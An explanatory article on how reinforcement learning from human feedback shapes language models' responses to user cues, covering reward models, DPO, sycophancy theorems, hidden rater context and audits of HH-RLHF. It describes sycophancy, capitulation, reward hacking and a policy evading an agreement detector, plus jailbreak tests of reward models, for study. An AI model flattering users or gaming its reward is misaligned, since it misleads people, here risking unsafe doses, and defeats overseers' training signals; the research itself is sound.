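# How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Shapes Model Responsiveness to User Context

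## How training on human feedback works, and what counts as user context

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give replies that people prefer. Developers show people two or more replies to the same message and record which one they pick. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its replies high scores. In 2022 the method helped turn text predictors into chat assistants, and developers still use versions of it in late 2026.

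People usually give an assistant more than a question. They may also state a belief, object to an earlier answer, mention a profession, sound frightened, or leave out something that matters. User context is everything a model can learn about the user from the conversation, a profile or stored memory, and a cue is one piece of it. People who compare replies notice how a reply treats the user, so training on their choices can change how a model responds to cues. This can help, as when a beginner gets a plainer explanation, or do harm, as when the model drops a correct answer because the user disliked it. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the human feedback itself.

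### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes, "I remember the limit for paracetamol is 8 grams a day. My back is killing me, so write me a plan for the week." The plan depends on a number that the user has misremembered. The usual adult maximum is 4 grams a day, and larger doses can damage the liver.

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it does not necessarily answer a question. Given a message about back pain, it may continue with more complaints or with a stranger's reply on a forum. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested models at successive stages of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and had to discard outputs in which the base model went on to invent questions. The training text also contains both correct and incorrect drug doses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception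 that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. After SFT, a model responds to the paracetamol message as an assistant would. Whether it corrects the 8-gram figure depends on what it learned in earlier training and on how often the demonstrations included corrections.

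Raters then compare replies. Suppose the SFT model produces two. The agreeing reply sympathizes and sets out a timetable at 8 grams a day. The correcting reply gives the 4-gram limit, offers a timetable below it, and asks about liver disease and alcohol. A rater who knows the limit will probably pick the correcting reply, but one who doesn't check may well pick the agreeing reply because it delivers what the user requested. The preference data include the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

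The reward model turns such choices into scores, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry formula. For a message $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

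The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the message changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so a comparison carries no information about absolute quality. If both replies wrongly accept the 8 grams, the reward model learns from the rater's pick which wrong reply is nicer to read.

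In the last step, policy optimization, the language model (now called the policy, $\pi$) trains against the reward model. The standard objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own replies. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on replies similar to those it was trained on.

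The objective has an exact solution: the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the SFT model corrects the user 60% of the time and agrees 40% of the time, and the agreeing reply scores one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 64%. With the cheaper penalty $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 83%. If the correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 20% at $\beta = 1$. The procedure can push either way, and the reward decides the direction. (Notation varies: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the penalty with $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization.)

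### PPO, DPO and RLVR

These three abbreviations often appear side by side, although they name changes to different parts of the pipeline.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the optimizer InstructGPT used. A developer cannot simply differentiate the objective, because text consists of discrete tokens, so PPO samples replies from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better-than-expected ones more probable. It limits how much each update can change the policy, and it does not change the raters or the reward model.

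DPO, direct preference optimization, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the reward appears as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy can then learn from the comparisons directly, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

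averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winning reply, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In its original form the method needs no sampling during training. It does still need preference data, so raters who favoured the 8-gram timetable would teach a DPO model to write it too.

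In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced RLVR as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers used RLVR instead of RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, so they did not need a noisy reward model. A program could check whether a reply to the back-pain message mentions 4 grams, but it could not easily check whether the reply suits a person in pain or should have asked about alcohol.

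### What the raters of 2022 judged

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Most prompts in the comparison data came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what someone else wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. During training, the raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

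The evaluation instructions are specific about user context. A helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it wrongly, and asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. A truthful reply refutes a false premise, such as the one in the instructions' example question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The correcting reply on paracetamol is clearly better under these rules, especially because medical advice counts as a high-stakes domain. The rule used during training put helpfulness first, which leaves more room to prefer the reply that gives the timetable. Contractors could also skip prompts with very unclear tasks, which may have removed some of the cases where a clarifying question would have been most useful.

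Anthropic gave its raters less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model about any text-based task and choose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies at each turn, so the rater was also the user. The workers followed their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The public release of these comparisons is called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless".

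None of this made the models less truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and Bai and colleagues also found gains for their larger models. Still, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes failed to detect false premises, and Bai and colleagues report that their reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

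### Post-training in 2026

Developers call all training after the base model post-training, and by 2026 it has many more stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe, which has eight. SFT comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages of tool use, then RLHF. The stages are mostly ordered from the hardest reward to game to the easiest. RLHF runs last because its reward is the easiest to game, and running it late means the model spends less time training on it.

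Chang and colleagues use "RLHF" for training against any learned reward model. In their RLHF stage, an existing open reward model scores replies to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. The training uses neither new human raters nor the crowdworkers' original choices. The stage raised the model's win rate on a set of hard open-ended prompts from 83% to 89%, as judged by an AI.

The Swiss public project Apertus relies on AI feedback, meaning preference labels or scores from a model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ran SFT, then RLVR, then DPO, and trained the smaller of their two models in a further stage towards a published charter of values. For DPO, they took an existing set of prompts and discarded its replies and labels. Another language model scored fresh replies from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Later in the process, where the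 policy generates replies as it trains, they kept only the helpfulness score, partly because the four scores were highly correlated. That is sensible on average, but a high correlation across ordinary prompts gives little assurance about cases like the paracetamol message, where the helpfulness and truthfulness scores might diverge.

Commercial developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in post-training, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and Google (2026) repeats the list in a July summary of Gemini's training data. Neither document gives quantities. A leading company evidently still trains on human judgements, but "RLHF" in a description of a 2026 model may mean anything from fresh human comparisons to a reward model someone else trained years earlier.

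### Kinds of cue, and when a reply should change

The cues that researchers study fall into five groups, which the paracetamol conversation can illustrate.

| Cue | Example | What should adapt | What should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | "The limit is 8 grams" | The reply addresses the error openly | The 4-gram limit |
| Objection | "No, you're wrong" | The reply rechecks and gives reasons | The limit, unless the objection brings evidence |
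| Identity or expertise | "I'm a nurse" | Vocabulary and detail | The limit |
| Emotion or vulnerability | "I can't take this any more" | Tone, priorities, offers of help | The limit |
| Missing information | No word on liver disease or other medicines | The reply asks, or states its assumptions | No invented details about the user |

Users sometimes imply their beliefs instead of stating them. Shapira and colleagues count a stance implied by the framing, as in a question about why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. Yang and colleagues use three benchmarks. In the first, objections grow stronger, from bare disagreement to a claim of authority, then an argument, and finally a citation. The second gives the model a short biography and the user's opinions. The third scores advice on personal dilemmas for emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing. None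 of these benchmarks tests whether the assistant should have asked a question first.

A reply should adapt its level and tone to the user, but its factual content should change only when the user's cue is evidence about the facts. If a user says "I have hepatitis," the advice should change, because the condition affects what dose is safe for them. "I'm sure it's 8 grams" is very weak evidence, since people often misremember doses. Other cases fall between these two and are harder to judge. A nurse's objection deserves more weight than a stranger's, though not enough to overturn a well-documented limit. A user's report of their own symptoms deserves a lot of weight, because nobody else in the conversation can observe them.

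The escalating-objection benchmark separates regressive yielding, where the model abandons a right answer, from progressive yielding, where it abandons a wrong one. A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect regressive score but would be useless to users who had caught it in a mistake.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else, as when the assistant confirms the 8 grams because the user seems sure of it. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model would make without any sign of the user's view, so an assistant that would have given the 8-gram limit anyway is wrong but not sycophantic. Capitulation is when the assistant first gives the right limit and then drops it because the user says "you're wrong" without giving a reason.

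Over-compliance is carrying out a request that the context shows to be mistaken, illogical or harmful. For example, a user might ask for a timetable for taking two cold remedies at full dose when both contain paracetamol. The user has stated no false belief for the assistant to agree with, but writing the timetable without comment would still be a serious failure.

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Bai and colleagues saw a form of it unrelated to agreement. At an earlier stage of their project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to over-optimizing the harmlessness score, since a stock cautious reply is enough to score well. To measure the general problem, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy trained against one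 of these models at first improved on both models' scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used in training began to score the policy higher than the other model did.

### Why studies of causes can disagree

Studies of what causes these failures examine different parts of training. A mathematical analysis can establish the effect of optimizing a reward that favours agreement, but how many real rewards do so has to be measured. An audit of preference data shows what raters liked, but not whether any policy learned to exploit it. A training experiment can isolate a cause by changing only the reward, although that reward is often artificial.

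Comparisons of training stages credit each stage with the change between the versions of a model saved before and after it. Yang and colleagues use this method to conclude that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy, because most of it is present after SFT. But if the SFT examples include replies from other finished assistants, those replies may reflect the assistants' own preference training, and the new model could learn its effects during SFT. Chang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain replies by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

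Tests of released assistants and records of live use capture behaviour that real users meet, but the effects of training, hidden instructions and stored memory are hard to separate because all three act at once. When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering in 2025, outsiders could see the behaviour but had to rely on the company's explanation of its cause.

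## What the mathematics predicts about agreement and hidden context

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can derive when optimizing a reward will make a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues first take the reward as given and derive how optimizing it changes agreement. They then derive what raters must have preferred for the reward to favour agreement. In their analysis, the reward model is given the relevant context, since the user's false belief is in the message. Other researchers have studied context that the reward model is not given, such as who the rater was and what that person needed.

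### How optimization changes the rate of agreement

Let $s$ be the strength of optimization, which is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s\, r(x,y)}}{Z_x(s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $Z_x(s)$ is the average of $e^{s r}$ over its replies, which makes the probabilities sum to one. A reply that the starting model would never give stays at zero.

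Now mark each reply with $A = 1$ if it endorses the user's false claim and $A = 0$ if it corrects it. The central theorem gives the change in the agreement rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, e^{s r}\big)}{Z_x(s)}$$

The covariance is positive when the agreeing replies have larger weights, on average, than the correcting ones. The formula follows because the new average of $A$ is the old average of $A e^{sr}$ divided by $Z_x(s)$, and subtracting the old average of $A$ leaves a covariance. This proof doesn't depend on what $A$ marks, so if $A$ instead marked replies that ask a clarifying question, the same formula would give the change in how often the model asks one.

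Suppose a user claims that the paracetamol limit is 8 grams, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Agreeing replies earn a reward of 1 and corrections earn 0. At strength 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing replies by $e \approx 2.72$, which raises their share to $0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7)$, or about 54%. At strength 2, the factor is 7.39 and the share is 76%.

A rate of false agreement that starts at 1% rises only to about 2.7% at strength 1. The covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement. This factor is 0.21 when $p$ is 30% but only 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to amplification. This is true in percentage points, but the rate of false agreement still nearly triples.

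The theorem covers only what preference optimization adds. In the example, the initial 30 points come from pretraining and SFT, and preference optimization adds the other 24. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy is present after SFT. Together, they would mean that preference optimization usually adds little.

### Weak and strong optimization

At low strength, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, and the change in agreement is approximately $s$ times the covariance of $A$ with the reward itself. Agreement then rises if

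$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 1] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 0]$$

Under the mean-gap condition, agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. In the example, the gap is 1, and the approximation predicts a rise of 2.1 points at strength 0.1, which matches the exact figure.

At higher optimization strengths $s$, average rewards can wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{sr}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the same average over its corrections. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and these exponential averages depend heavily on the few highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare, very high-scoring corrections reverse an initial rise in agreement. The opposite case, in which agreement falls at first and then rises, is more worrying. Suppose every correction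 earns 1, while agreeing replies earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, perhaps because the reward model overrates one flattering style. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and at strength 0.2 agreement falls from 30% to 29%. At strength 1 it rises to 71%, because the exponential weighting strongly favors the replies that score 5.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling $N$ replies and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-$N$ selection. Its effect on agreement has the same form:

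$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, U_x^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U_x(y)$ is the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher than $y$. In the original example, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four samples are corrections. That happens with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, so agreement is again 76%. (The theorem assumes that no two replies tie. Here only replies of the same kind tie, so the result is unaffected.)

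Best-of-$N$ depends only on how the reward ranks replies. If the reward for agreement were 0.01 instead of 1, best-of-4 would still return an agreeing reply 76% of the time, while a policy trained at strength 1 would barely change, agreeing 30.2% of the time. A tiny reward advantage for agreement can therefore have a large effect in best-of-$N$, provided that nearly every agreeing reply has it.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

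When the reward comes from human comparisons, any gap has to come from the raters. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing reply $y_1$ and one correcting reply $y_0$, can reveal whether raters like agreement. Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply into log-odds and average over such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

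If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on unlimited data learns reward differences equal to these log-odds, so $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. The gap of 1 in the example means that raters choose the agreeing reply in 73% of mixed pairs. If they chose it in 55%, the gap would be 0.2, and agreement would rise to 34% at strength 1.

The share of comparisons that agreeing replies win does not determine the sign of $B(x)$. Suppose that four in five agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the remaining fifth are absurd and win 2% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 52% of mixed pairs overall, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.28, because the absurd replies lose by a much larger margin than the plausible ones win by. Weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. At strength 1, though, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, because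 training discards the absurd replies and keeps the plausible ones. An audit of preference data would need both the margins and the intended strength of training to predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

Real choices may not fit Bradley-Terry. Shapira and colleagues construct four replies for which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They also prove that if every mixed-pair probability, both actual and predicted, lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the mean gap is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, a $B(x)$ above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. A $B(x)$ of 0.22 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply in about 56% of pairs, if the rate is the same for every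 pair.

The bias is a preference for whatever the user believes. It can favor agreement with a user who thinks a vaccine is dangerous and also with one who thinks it has no side effects. Balancing the dataset between the two sides of a controversy will not remove the bias, because the reward model can learn to reward agreement from both.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the writer's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies. The bias should then be stronger in Anthropic's 2022 data, where crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, than in OpenAI's, where contractors mostly rated replies to customers' prompts. Comparing the existing datasets could not isolate this effect, because the two companies' instructions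 and models also differed. A proper test would have to vary only who does the rating.

Hiring more raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) deals with a different source of bias, the state raters are in while they work, and points out that shared working conditions can bias all their judgements in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree with each other will not catch such a bias. Nor will it catch a misconception that most raters share, because the rater who knows the 4-gram limit will look like the unreliable one.

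Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models and found a positive mean gap on roughly 30–40% of prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a pressure towards agreement that varies in size, and even in sign, between kinds of conversation.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

A developer may want to keep the benefits of RLHF without making the model agree more often with false claims. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, in KL divergence, among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model.

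They solve this as a constrained optimization problem, but there is a shorter derivation when every reply either agrees or corrects. A policy can differ from the RLHF optimum in its overall share of agreeing replies, or in the relative probabilities of replies within the agreeing group and within the corrections. Only the overall share violates the constraint, so the closest permissible policy lowers that share to its starting value and keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing reply does this, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor before rescaling.

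To find $\lambda$, recall that RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. The penalty multiplies them by $e^{-s\lambda}$. The two effects cancel when

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{s} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, RLHF already reduces agreement and the right penalty is zero. In the original example, $m_1 = e^s$ and $m_0 = 1$, so the penalty is $\lambda = 1$ at every strength. Agreeing replies then get a reward of $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as corrections, and agreement returns to 30%. In the case with the rare flattering style, the penalty is zero at strength 0.2 but about 1.76 at strength 1.

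This penalty prevents the increase but doesn't reduce the original 30%. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every message would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one $\lambda$ for all false-belief messages. This version keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but the rate on individual messages can still rise or fall.

Deciding when to apply the penalty is the harder problem. The developer needs a detector that recognizes even implied agreement, and must also know which users are wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to endorse claims in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

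The other idealizations are unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models generalize from limited data, and real optimizers stop early or exploit errors in the reward.

The analysis also assumes that training on one message doesn't affect how the model responds to others. In an actual network, rewarding warmth towards a distressed user might make the model more likely to accept a wrong dose stated by someone else. Whether it does can't be determined from the theorems and has to be tested in training experiments.

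### Context that the reward model cannot see

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or profession, or the instructions the rater was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the idea in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that developers usually pool comparisons from many people, who differ in expertise, attention and values.

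Suppose 60% of users want reply A, 40% want reply B, and nothing in their messages tells them apart. The reward model fits the data best when it predicts that a rater picks A with probability 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward must then exceed B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, for every user. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the optimal policy gives A 60% of the time at optimization strength 1 and 88% at strength 5. With the same user preferences, stronger optimization therefore gives the minority the reply they want less often.

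The split also doesn't show how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to US colleges. Most of the students who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. As a result, some poorer students never learn how they could afford college, even though reading about the grant would only slightly annoy the majority.

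More data of the same kind cannot fix this. In one hypothetical population, half the users value reply B 3 points more than reply A, and the other half value it 1 point less. In a second, half value B 1 point more and half value it 3 points less. If everyone picks the reply they value more, both populations split evenly, so their comparisons look identical. But B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, so no method that uses only the comparisons can be right about both. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend this impossibility to raters who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, as long as the data do not identify who made which choice.

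### Preference learning as a Borda count

With more than two replies, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled, uniformly sampled pairs ranks the replies by Borda count, a known voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

A numerical example from their proofs shows what can go wrong. The descriptions of the replies below are added for illustration, as if people were asking how much paracetamol they can take.

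| Reply | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dosing table | 10 to 60% of users, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| General leaflet | 3 to 90% of users, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The dosing table beats each of the other replies in 60% of comparisons and has by far the highest average value. The leaflet still gets the highest reward, because it beats "Ask a pharmacist" 90% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

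Without "Ask a pharmacist" in the comparisons, the dosing table would have won. The rewards for two replies can thus depend on which other replies the raters saw. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has the same property, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, raising a third reply's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking. Survey options are not chatbot replies, but the result suggests that the problem can arise outside constructed examples.

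In another of their examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, a second strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. DPO favours medium length, although long and short summaries both have a higher average value. An assistant trained this way could look unresponsive to its users simply because a middling reply loses few comparisons.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single reward model as representing a "mythical user" and work out how badly real users can fare as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the population where that ratio is largest. Let $k$ measure how consistently raters pick the higher-utility reply, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least about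 $k/2$, so at $k = 5$ some population gets at most about 40% of the utility it could have had. RLHF's distortion is at least about $k$ when the policy can move freely, and can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy must stay close to the starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats head to head on average, has a distortion near $k/2$ in both settings. These are worst-case results and do not estimate the loss in a typical population.

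Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the average-utility ranking if the context varies raters' opinions of each reply independently and with the same distribution, and a further technical condition holds. Raters' random lapses of attention might come close to meeting these requirements, but a rater's profession would not, because it raises the value of some replies and lowers that of others.

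### When showing the context removes the problem

Suppose the 60% are nurses who choose the technical reply A nine times in ten, and the 40% are parents who choose the plain reply B nine times in ten. When their ratings are pooled, A wins 58% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.32 in favour of A for everyone. If each message includes "I'm a nurse" or "I'm a parent", the reward model can learn a gap of 2.2 in favour of A for nurses and the same gap in favour of B for parents. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, then at strength 1 each group gets its preferred reply 90% of the time.

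Siththaranjan and colleagues came across this effect while preparing an experiment in which they wanted to hide whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They used HH-RLHF, which contains both kinds of judgement. Reward models trained on the original data could predict the right standard from the message, because the harmlessness data mostly contained attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the context, the researchers had to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, using GPT-3.5.

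They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. The model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range signals that raters may have applied different standards. Ranking replies by the bottom of the range cut the share of prompts where the harmful reply won from 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way is a cautious fallback when the context is unknown, but it does not recover what a particular user wanted.

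Conditioning on context only works if the reward model identifies the right context and uses it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) prove that the error in a predicted reward difference is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make even when given the true context. The second is the difference between its predictions for the true context and for the context it assumed. This second part is large when assuming the wrong context changes the prediction substantially, which is also when a clarifying question would be most valuable.

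To test the first part, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which reply is better. Existing preference models did better when given the context, but often failed to take full account of it. Training on these reversals improved the models considerably. When users do not state the relevant context, a system may be able to infer it from their earlier choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples.

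Conditioning on context also brings back the problem of agreement. If a reward model's input can include "I'm a nurse," it can usually also include "I'm sure it's 8 grams." If raters prefer technical replies after the first cue and agreeing replies after the second, the model learns both patterns in the same way, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish useful adaptation from sycophancy. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy for everyone may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For the paracetamol question, the developer would then need a source for the 4-gram limit other than the raters' preferences.

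## Audits of preference data and reward models

The previous section's formulas don't show whether raters reward agreement with users who are wrong. Researchers can check this by taking pairs of replies that people have already compared, labelling how far each reply agrees with the user, and counting how often raters preferred the one that agreed more. They can test a reward model similarly, by having it score replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user.

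### The 2023 analysis of HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, or a better match for the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

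Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 for a tie, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature shifted a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, though an authoritative tone had a stronger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which would raise a 30% rate of agreement to 35% at optimization strength 1.

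However, the belief-matching feature covers both giving a vegan user a vegan recipe and confirming a user's mistaken belief that the limit for paracetamol is 8 grams. The regression also holds truthfulness fixed, so the weight describes a choice between two replies that GPT-4 judged equally truthful. Preferring the one that suits the user better may be good judgement.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and sorted them by how probable Claude 2 rated them. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They selected each persuasive reply by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

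The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception above corrections without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions tested. The agreeing replies probably scored higher partly because they were more detailed. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored above the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing replies still scored higher 45% of the time.

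Five crowdworkers per pair then chose between the explained correction and the agreeing reply, without internet access. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the false belief themselves, so a wish to be told they were right can't explain every mistake, and some were presumably persuaded by the agreeing reply. The test was demanding, though, because ordinary raters rarely face a falsehood selected from thousands for its appeal.

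Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured the truth chose. The reward model did better when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, so it evidently could score corrections more highly but needed a cue from the user.

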